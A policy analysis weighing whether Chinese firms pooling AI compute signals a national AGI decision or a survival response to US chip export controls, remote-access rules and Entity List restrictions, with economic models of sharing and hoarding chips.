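# US Export Controls and Entity Listings as an Explanation for Chinese Compute Pooling

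## Two explanations for Chinese firms pooling computing power

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Chinese developers have less of it than they want. The United States requires a licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China, and its Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations, many of them Chinese, that may receive US-controlled goods only under licence. Some Chinese companies have started to pool the compute they can get. They plan shared clusters, rent from the same providers and, occasionally, move one firm's AI staff into another's.

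When Chinese firms pool computing power, it may be an early sign that China's leaders have decided to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and are gathering the machines for it. Or the firms may be short of chips and pooling them to stay in business. A foreign government that mistakes a shortage for a national AGI programme could start racing against a programme that doesn't exist, while one that makes the opposite mistake could be late to notice a real programme.

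### Why training needs many chips together

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, does not fit into the memory of one chip, and one chip would need thousands of years to do the arithmetic. Developers therefore split the work. Each group of chips holds part of the model and processes part of the text, and after every step the chips exchange results so that all the parameters are updated together. One slow connection delays all the chips, so developers prefer one large cluster with very fast internal links. This puts small owners at a disadvantage, since ten firms with 10,000 chips each, in ten cities, have less usable training capacity than one firm with 100,000 chips in a single building.

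*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 AI supercomputers and finds that their computing performance doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If the trend holds, the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips and cost $200 billion. Few companies can pay for that alone, and a Chinese company may be unable to buy the chips even if it has the money.

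### Sharing, renting and merging

Pooling means bringing compute held by separate owners into common use. Companies can do this by sharing a cluster, renting from a common provider or merging.

One example of sharing is a September 2026 plan by JD Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, and Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip), to build a cluster of 100,000 domestic GPUs. Companies across industries will be able to use the cluster, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026).

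Some Chinese firms rent computing power. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026), and its rivals ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar deals abroad. Firms that rent this way keep their models and data to themselves and have at most a provider in common.

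A merger is the fullest form of pooling, since it puts all the firms' resources under one management. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up led by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, is a well-known case among AI developers that stopped short of a merger. In January 2025 it announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud. KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* reports that Alibaba's own model division made offers to members of 01.AI's pre-training team, which trains its large general models, and that Alibaba Cloud absorbed the infrastructure team. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* carries Lee's statement that 01.AI was not selling the team, the company's infrastructure or its computing resources, which would mean that staff moved to Alibaba but the hardware did not.

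Some of these arrangements are stronger evidence of a national programme than others. A secret Chinese project would be very unlikely to rely on machines leased from Oracle, because an American company could switch them off. Two leading laboratories combining their clusters would be stronger evidence.

### What would count as an AGI decision

An AGI decision is a choice by China's top leadership to make building AGI soon a national priority and to commit resources to it at the expense of other goals. Governments praise and fund many technologies at once, so such a decision would show in what the leadership gave up, e.g. chips that would otherwise have gone to factories, hospitals or internet companies' recommendation systems.

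The Chinese government's general support for AI doesn't show that it has chosen to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) over other goals. In 2017 China's State Council issued a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), a study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that the plan also lays the groundwork for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". After reviewing hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that the phrase refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which may or may not reach the human level. An official text that uses the phrase therefore doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing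 has chosen AGI.

Self-reliance in chips is a separate aim from building AGI, but the two are easy to confuse because both can involve reorganising hardware and companies. In May 2025 the chipmaker Hygon announced plans to acquire the server maker Sugon. Both companies had been on the Entity List since 2019. Caixin Global's *State-Backed Chip and Server Firms to Merge Amid Self-Reliance Drive* (2025) presented the deal as a way to compete with Huawei at home and with Nvidia, AMD and Intel from abroad. Hygon dropped the $16 billion plan that December, citing changed market conditions and the complexity of the merger, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025). Even a completed merger would have revealed little about AGI, because a government that didn't believe in AGI would still want servers that Washington cannot cut off.

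A company's ambition does not amount to a national decision either. In June 2021, Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, announced a trillion-parameter model and declared the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model. Hannas and colleagues record this goal along with similar aims at other firms. The announcement is evidence of what Alibaba wanted, or of what it wanted investors and recruits to hear.

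### The warning inference

Intelligence analysts watch for indicators, which are observable events that they think signal a hidden decision or programme. The argument for treating pooling as an indicator is that an AGI programme needs concentrated compute and outsiders can see compute being concentrated, so when Chinese compute visibly pools, an AGI programme is probably under way.

Pooling is weak evidence of a decision to pursue AGI. Such a decision would require pooling, and pooling is easy to see, but firms might also pool for other reasons, such as US export controls. The argument therefore needs the premise that pooling would be unlikely without an AGI decision, which people who make the argument seldom state.

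The stated premises are only partly secure. The recent history of frontier training supports the premise that an AGI programme needs concentrated compute, but some practitioners now doubt that bigger clusters are worth the trouble. Lockwood (2026), who supported the training of a very large model on a very large cluster at Microsoft, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the results did not justify the effort. His objection concerns the single giant machine and leaves open how much compute a programme would need in total, since developers can spread experiments, the production of training data and the running of finished models over many sites. An AGI programme might then rely on claims to chips at many sites, without a new building that could be photographed.

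A state that wanted to gather compute would also find much of it outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that most AI compute worldwide probably goes to other users. It makes no separate claim about China, but if the pattern holds there too, a national programme would have to change who uses the chips, not just how many there are.

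Outsiders can see mostly construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building, using satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. Contractors began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, which Epoch inferred partly from the coloured smears that spinning cooling-tower fans produce in the images. By August 2026 Epoch put the capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the customary unit) and the power supply for the computers at 170 megawatts.

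Almost none of this satellite evidence concerns pooling. Epoch identifies Huawei as the owner of the chips, but ownership does not establish who trains what on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* distinguishes the compute that a developer uses from the compute that it owns. In *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), Irene Zhang of the newsletter ChinaTalk writes that satellite data do not translate neatly into amounts of compute, because outsiders do not know which chips are inside a building or how heavily the operator uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless it obtains more information, for instance through rules that require suppliers to identify their customers.

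Analysts therefore learn about pooling mainly from press releases, stock-exchange filings and leaks. Commercial pooling is overrepresented in these sources because companies that want customers for a joint cluster will advertise it, while a ministry can reassign chips among laboratories without announcing it.

### The survival explanation

The survival explanation is the hypothesis that Chinese firms pool computing power because US restrictions leave them too little to compete alone. It doesn't depend on any assumption about what the Chinese government wants.

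Suppose that training a competitive model takes 60,000 chips for three months, and that each of three companies can obtain only 20,000. Alone, each company would need nine months. If they combine their chips and take turns, and the larger cluster loses no efficiency, the first model is ready after three months, the second after six and the third after nine. No company finishes later than it would have alone, and two finish much earlier. The companies therefore have a reason to pool even if they only want to sell chatbots, though they also have to agree on who goes first, which is hard for competitors.

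Inferior chips also encourage pooling. Hsiao (2026), in *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite*, reported from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that the Chinese response to the American limits was to link thousands of domestic processors into one system instead of chasing single-chip performance. A buyer who needs several weak processors to replace a strong one needs a bigger cluster for the same job. The shortage would therefore lead to some concentration of hardware for engineering reasons, even without a political decision.

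Developers do complain that computing power is scarce. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 marks out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). MiniMax's engineers redesigned the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and Yan put the gain in overall efficiency at 55-fold in two months. MiniMax responded to the shortage without pooling, so the survival explanation makes pooling more likely but not inevitable.

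Officials may have a similar motive. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, reads the plan as evidence that US export controls are pushing China towards policies for using compute more efficiently. If she is right, even pooling at the state's request could be an attempt to make better use of limited compute. Planners have reason to connect idle chips in one province with users waiting for compute in another, whatever they think of AGI.

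The survival explanation conflicts with the unstated premise that firms would be unlikely to pool compute without a decision to build AGI. It is compatible with the claims that an AGI programme would need concentrated compute and that outsiders could see some of it. The strength of pooling as evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of pooling if Beijing has decided to build AGI divided by the probability of pooling if it has not. Chip scarcity raises the second probability, so seeing firms pool gives an analyst less reason to change an opinion about Beijing. That opinion may still be correct, since a chip shortage and a decision to build AGI can coexist.

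### The inference in a monitoring proposal and in two works of fiction

Hannas and colleagues proposed in July 2022 that the United States set up an "indications and warning watchboard" for Chinese progress towards general AI. The watchboard would combine a database of Chinese institutions and scientists with automatic searches of scholarly literature, news and the internet. Analysts would turn lists of indicators into 100 to 200 search terms, search for them at intervals and follow up on the alerts.

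Hannas and colleagues' list of general indicators includes "increases in/concentrations of compute resources (including virtual networks)". Other indicators include "black" AI programmes, the disappearance of significant researchers, larger budgets and the expansion of physical plant, as well as less alarming activities such as seminars on AGI and research on AI safety. Hannas and colleagues call the lists a first attempt, use them to direct an analyst's attention and attach no probabilities. They ask who in China is taking what steps towards general AI, a wider question than whether the leadership has made an AGI decision, so it would be unfair to attribute the full warning inference to them. A later reader could still mistake an item on the list for a finding. The study also appeared three months before Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, and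 an indicator chosen before the shortage may mean something different during it.

One of the study's examples shows how hard the indicator is to apply. The Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center opened in May 2021. That same month, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general-AI platform for the city, and in July the institute presented a model that used the centre's compute. Hannas and colleagues concede that they missed the opening, although it was public. If they had noticed it, they would have seen concentrated compute and a declared general-AI project in one place, but they still would not have known whether the top leadership had made any decision or whether a city, an institute and a chip supplier had found it useful to work together.

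In 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month story about how AGI might arrive. In the story, by mid-2026 export controls and a lack of government support have left China with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The General Secretary, previously suspicious of software companies, commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise research. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a collective around a fictional company called DeepCent. China builds a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends over 80% of new chips there, while the collective controls almost half of the country's AI compute. The companies pool their resources in stages, at first sharing only ideas, then by the end of the year sharing trained models and dividing tasks among their data centres. One site might train a new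 model while another runs experiments.

In AI 2027, China's centralisation of compute is a decision to pursue AGI, and it leaves fewer chips for other users. The AI Futures Project also distinguishes this decision from the pursuit of self-reliance in hardware, explaining in a footnote that the party was pushing its semiconductor industry in earnest before it took AI research seriously. Yet China centralises because it lacks compute. In the scenario's summary, it falls behind largely for that reason and sends its new chips to the zone to catch up. An analyst inside the story could correctly attribute the zone to either an AGI decision or American export controls, because the controls helped bring about the decision.

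The real 2026 has looked different so far. Osawa reported in October, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, that three big companies from other parts of the Chinese technology industry had begun developing their own large language models, which is the opposite of merging into one collective. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The fictional zone, by contrast, matches a top American laboratory.

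ChinaTalk's scenarios of July 2026, which the newsletter labels hypothetical, are also fiction. In them, the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops GLM 6, an imaginary model with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. In one scenario, Zhipu releases the model to everyone. In another, ministries and trusted companies get it first. In the third, the state keeps the full version for itself, makes Zhipu its national champion and helps to "persuade" other Chinese developers to sign away their compute, both on the mainland and at rented data centres in Southeast Asia. Four ChinaTalk contributors assigned probabilities to the outcomes.

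| Contributor | Open release | Trusted users first | State keeps the model, rivals sign over compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The estimates vary widely, even though the contributors work together and read the same sources. Jordan thinks Xi Jinping learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs itself. Zhang gives more weight to China's history of secret strategic projects, such as the Mao-era nuclear and satellite programme, and expects that outsiders would never find out. The estimates apply to the whole scenario, and the transfer of compute is one detail of it. A contributor could believe in a secret state model without believing that rivals would give up their chips for it.

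They are not probabilities of an AGI decision either. In ChinaTalk's story, the state acts because it wants to own a cyberweapon and deny it to others. Compute ends up with one company because officials insist on it. Under the warning inference, that concentration would point to AGI, but the leadership could have insisted on it without considering AGI at all.

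## Chip and cloud controls: a shortage for every Chinese developer

Unlike the Entity List, US chip export controls apply to every Chinese buyer. A seller needs a licence to send an Nvidia H100 to a military laboratory or to an unknown start-up in Hangzhou. The controls therefore give every Chinese developer a reason to use compute sparingly. Whether developers also pool it depends on how many chips still reach China and whether sharing would help them finish their models sooner.

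### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls, released its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule targets China's sourcing, production and development of semiconductors, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

A chip needed a licence under that rule if it reached two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832. The second limit was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips.

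The communication limit made sense for a rule about large clusters, which depend on fast links, but it still allowed the sale of chips with slower links, however fast their arithmetic. Nvidia slowed the links of its A100 and H100 chips and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed.

BIS closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule dropped the communication limit, so a chip was controlled if its arithmetic score, now called total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800. To prevent designers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed below 4,800, the rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of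 at least 5.92 came under the same control. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density is only about 2.9 because the chip is large for its modest performance.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
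|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

Because the limits are fixed while the best chips keep improving, a developer confined to chips below those limits falls further behind every year, even if Washington adds no new rules. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip becomes about 4.3 times as fast in three years.

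Chinese chipmakers could fill the gap if they could make enough good chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to prevent that too. In December 2024 it added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The memory controls matter because even a fast processor is idle while it waits for data. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places this rule in a series that BIS issued in the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the second Trump administration.

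### Tightening and easing since 2025

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it would need one. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

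The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the H200 decision into law. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, unlike Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

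As conditions of the easing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires that sales to China not take factory capacity away from American customers, that the recipient have adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the United States for testing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the government collects a 25% tariff on them there before they go on to China.

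Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the easing would shrink the gap between the best chip under control and the best chip China can buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, which is also the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's, so the calculation appears to replace the H20 with the H200 as the best chip China can buy.

US licensing of H200 sales to China has led to few deliveries. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November, Colette Kress,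 Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. As of early December 2026, exporters can still apply for licences to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia isn't shipping any.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing power over a network. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. The rules governed shipments of chips, and remote access does not require shipping a chip to the customer.

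According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, suppliers have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary therefore faced the same restriction as ByteDance in Beijing, but a Malaysian cloud company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

Some Chinese firms may have bought chips abroad anyway. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) raises the question of whether Chinese companies used the resulting confusion to acquire Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying that the 2023 licence requirement had applied all along.

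Three Chinese companies that would each have preferred to own a data centre in Johor had a legal reason to rent from the same provider instead. They would have appeared to be pooling compute, although they were only using the form of access that American law still allowed.

That form of access is now closing. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide case by case, so the rule is not a ban. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" chips, but only because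 an executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

BIS set the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Tencent's planned lease of 100,000 GPUs from Oracle would be more than 130 times the threshold if the chips were H100s, and more if they were newer.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", sites with network connections that let them share work as a single unit. A provider therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's 10,000 chips among twenty connected buildings. It could put a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected buildings, but these would be of little use for training a large model. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers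 after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

Providers that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Much of the existing rental business can therefore go on for now. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and may still change it. Morrison Foerster also call some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable, which suggests that some providers may dispute them.

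The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees. This exemption could greatly help a company like ByteDance, which could run its recommendations on rented chips in Southeast Asia and use the chips this frees in China to train models.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion to China likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad by reducing the ways a factory can show that a chip isn't meant for AI.

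### How large the shortage is

The recent figures on Chinese chip supply each cover one source of chips, and they rest on very different evidence.

Licensed imports are the best documented. Nvidia reported earning $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. This fits a Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne, that said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that Washington had approved ten buyers.

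The licences give a rough idea of how much more the buyers wanted. Ten companies with allowances of up to 100,000 each could have bought up to a million chips, at least ten times what Nvidia appears to have sold them in the quarter. That figure overstates demand if companies applied for more than they expected to use, as they might well do if unsure of another chance. But it also leaves out developers that had no licence.

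About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November to enter the mainland, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. China's own import policy is therefore causing part of the present shortage. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so these chips would provide more than seven times the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger site.

The output of Chinese factories is harder to establish. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He did not explain how his department reached that number, and as a defender of the controls he has some interest in a low one. The estimate is also more than a year old. If the chips at Horinger are Ascends, which are weaker than the H100, that site alone held well over 81,000 of them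 by August 2026, and Huawei has other customers.

Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. If Megaspeed had spent the whole sum on chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought 400,000. Anywhere from none to most of these could have reached China, and most of them would be several times as many chips as a quarter of legal trade. Smuggled chips would ease the shortage without producing much visible pooling, since a company that holds them has good reason not to announce a joint cluster.

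Overseas rental is just as hard to measure. BIS gave no figure for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Tencent's planned lease alone would cover about as many chips as Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter, so an estimate that counts only chips inside China must be well below what the biggest companies can use.

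These numbers support the claim that large Chinese buyers wanted far more advanced chips than they could get through legal trade in 2026, though they don't add up to a reliable total. A company that can sign a lease with Oracle has had a way around the shortage, at least until February, while a start-up with little money and no foreign subsidiary mostly has not. Smaller firms will therefore probably feel the pressure to pool first, and larger ones will probably feel more of it once the new rule takes full effect.

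### When sharing pays

A shortage alone does not make two rivals want to share chips. Suppose firms A and B each have 20,000 chips, and each plans a training run that would take 90 days on 40,000 chips. Working alone, both would finish on day 180. If they combined their chips into one cluster and A went first, A would finish on day 90 and B would still finish on day 180.

The gain comes entirely from running the jobs one after the other. If A and B ran their jobs side by side on the joint cluster, each with half the chips, both would finish on day 180 again.

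In practice, a joint cluster loses some efficiency. The two firms may own different chips, the connections between their buildings may be slow, and engineers have to move software and data between runs. Suppose this lengthens running time by a tenth. A now finishes on day 99 and B on day 198. A still finishes 81 days earlier than if B had refused, but B finishes 18 days later, so B will refuse.

A could pay B to take the second turn. If a day's delay costs either firm $1 million, B would need at least $18 million, and A would pay up to $81 million. The firms could also draw lots for the first turn. Each would then finish on day 148.5 on average, still earlier than day 180. Such deals stop being worthwhile once the joint cluster lengthens running time by a third, because the firms would then finish on days 120 and 240, an average of 180.

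This calculation assumes that a day is worth the same to both firms and ignores competition between them. Working alone, A and B would release their models on the same day. Under the agreement, A's model is on the market for 99 days before B's. If A uses that time to win B's customers, some of A's gain is B's loss, and B may ask for more than the agreement is worth to A. Rivals therefore have less to gain from sharing than they would if the number of days saved were all that mattered.

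Sharing is much easier when one firm has idle chips. Suppose A needs 60 days to prepare its data before it can start. B can use all 40,000 chips until then and its own 20,000 afterwards. Even if the joint phase runs a tenth slower, B finishes around day 131 instead of day 180. A still starts and finishes on schedule, and it earns rent. Neither firm has to let the other go first, and they don't need to trust each other much. Cloud providers offer the same arrangement on a larger scale, so renting is a more natural response to scarcity than a cluster shared among competitors.

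A merger also saves compute by removing a duplicate training run. Two independent firms use 7.2 million chip-days to train two similar models, but a merged firm needs only one. With the same loss of a tenth, it finishes on day 99, using just under 4 million chip-days. It could instead run all 40,000 chips until day 198 and train a single model with twice the compute that either firm had planned. A joint laboratory that trains one model for both owners would save as much without a merger.

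Two separate teams may try different designs, so one may still work if the other fails. Firms that merge or build a joint model lose that backup, and their founders and investors lose control of their companies. But this is the only arrangement considered here that reduces the amount of computing to be done, so a severe shortage should push firms towards it even if they could never agree on whose turn comes first.

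This arithmetic doesn't depend on export controls. If chips were freely on sale and A had the money, it could buy another 20,000 and finish on day 90 without B's help. A poor start-up in California faces the same problem as A. Because of the controls, Chinese firms with plenty of money face it too.

### Hoarding

Scarcity can also make firms less willing to share. A company that lends out its idle chips risks needing them before it gets them back. That risk is small when the company can easily rent replacements, but in a shortage it may have to delay a model.

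Suppose a firm has 5,000 chips that will be idle for 60 days, and it could earn $14.4 million by renting them out at $2 per chip per hour. Suppose also that an urgent project has a one-in-ten chance of needing them during that time. If the firm could then rent replacements for the full 60 days at $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $21.6 million. The expected cost of renting out its own chips would be about $2.2 million, so the firm should do it. If there are no replacements and a delay would cost $200 million, the expected cost is $20 million, which exceeds the rental income, so the firm should keep its chips idle.

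Changes in American policy strengthen this motive. Within about nine months, Washington restricted the H20, allowed it again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then allowed the H200. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, and two days later the rule on overseas data centres came into force. A buyer who has lived through these changes will get as many chips as possible whenever they are available and keep them.

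The licences may also discourage sharing. The January 2026 conditions include security procedures and the screening of remote users. A company that opened its H200 cluster to several competitors would have more users to screen and more to explain to its American supplier, and it might lose its next delivery if it made a mistake.

Hoarding also makes the shortage worse for everyone else, which gives a government one more reason to order firms to share.

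The survival explanation therefore fits best where firms have predictable idle time, where a provider acts as an intermediary between competitors, or where a firm can no longer continue alone. Leading developers with large stocks of good chips have the strongest reasons not to share them. If these developers handed control of their chips to a common project without payment, the shortage alone would not explain it well.

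### Why weaker chips favour larger sites

The controls affect the quality of Chinese chips as well as their number. Weaker domestic chips require bigger clusters for the same work. They also raise the minimum efficient scale, the cluster size beyond which further growth does little to lower the cost of computing.

Reliability is one reason. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 20,000 chips has a failure about every 2.2 hours. If domestic chips are a third as fast, the same work takes 60,000 of them, and at the same failure rate one fails every 44 minutes. Each failure can interrupt the whole training run, so the operator has to save the model's state more often, keep spare machines ready and employ people who can find faults quickly.

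Many of these costs do not grow in proportion to the number of chips. Engineers have to adapt the training software to the new chip only once, whether the cluster has 20,000 chips or 100,000. If that work and the network design cost $300 million, they add $15,000 per chip to the smaller cluster and $3,000 per chip to the larger one. A small developer that could have run a few thousand Nvidia chips with standard software may be unable to afford to do the same with domestic ones.

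Chipmakers like Huawei, large cloud providers and state-owned operators are best placed to bear such costs. Other developers can then rent from them. This would bring many tenants onto a few big sites without an agreement among the tenants or an order from the government.

The effect is strongest for training. Running a finished model for customers usually takes much smaller groups of chips, which a provider can spread over many buildings. A developer might therefore rent time on a large domestic cluster for training and serve its users from a modest number of its own chips.

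## The Entity List: a penalty on named firms

The Entity List restricts organisations by name. A developer that BIS adds to the list needs a licence for almost anything American, including ordinary servers and software, while its unlisted competitors need one only for controlled chips and tools.

### How a listing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation, and later widened it to cover threats to US national security and foreign policy interests in general. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the procedure. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted against those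 interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They can remove it only by a unanimous vote.

Each entry states which goods need a licence and how officials will judge applications. For most Chinese computing firms, the licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, which means American products, software and technology anywhere in the world and some foreign goods with American content. Officials presume they will refuse applications. Exporters may still apply, but the Commerce Department generally denies such licences, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025).

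The licence requirement applies whether the listed firm is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, so the firm can't avoid it by buying through a distributor. Some entries have a numbered footnote that extends the restriction to goods foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* sets separate conditions for each footnote. Footnote 1 marks Huawei companies and footnote 4 marks firms in advanced computing. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence to make a chip for a footnote 4 firm, even if the chip never passes through the United States.

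Unlike the Treasury's blocking sanctions, the Entity List doesn't freeze a firm's property or forbid Americans to deal with it. A listed firm may still sell its products, raise money, hire engineers and buy Chinese goods. It can probably also rent computing time from an unlisted Chinese cloud company, because remote access has not counted as a shipment. A listing therefore gives a firm another reason to rent computing power instead of buying it.

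### Who is on the list

These are some of the listings that matter most for Chinese AI and computing.

| Date | Organisations | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology | American processors in supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions |
| May 2019 | Huawei | Alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran |
| June 2019 | Sugon, Hygon and two related chip companies, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military uses of high-performance computers; for the chip companies, their ownership |
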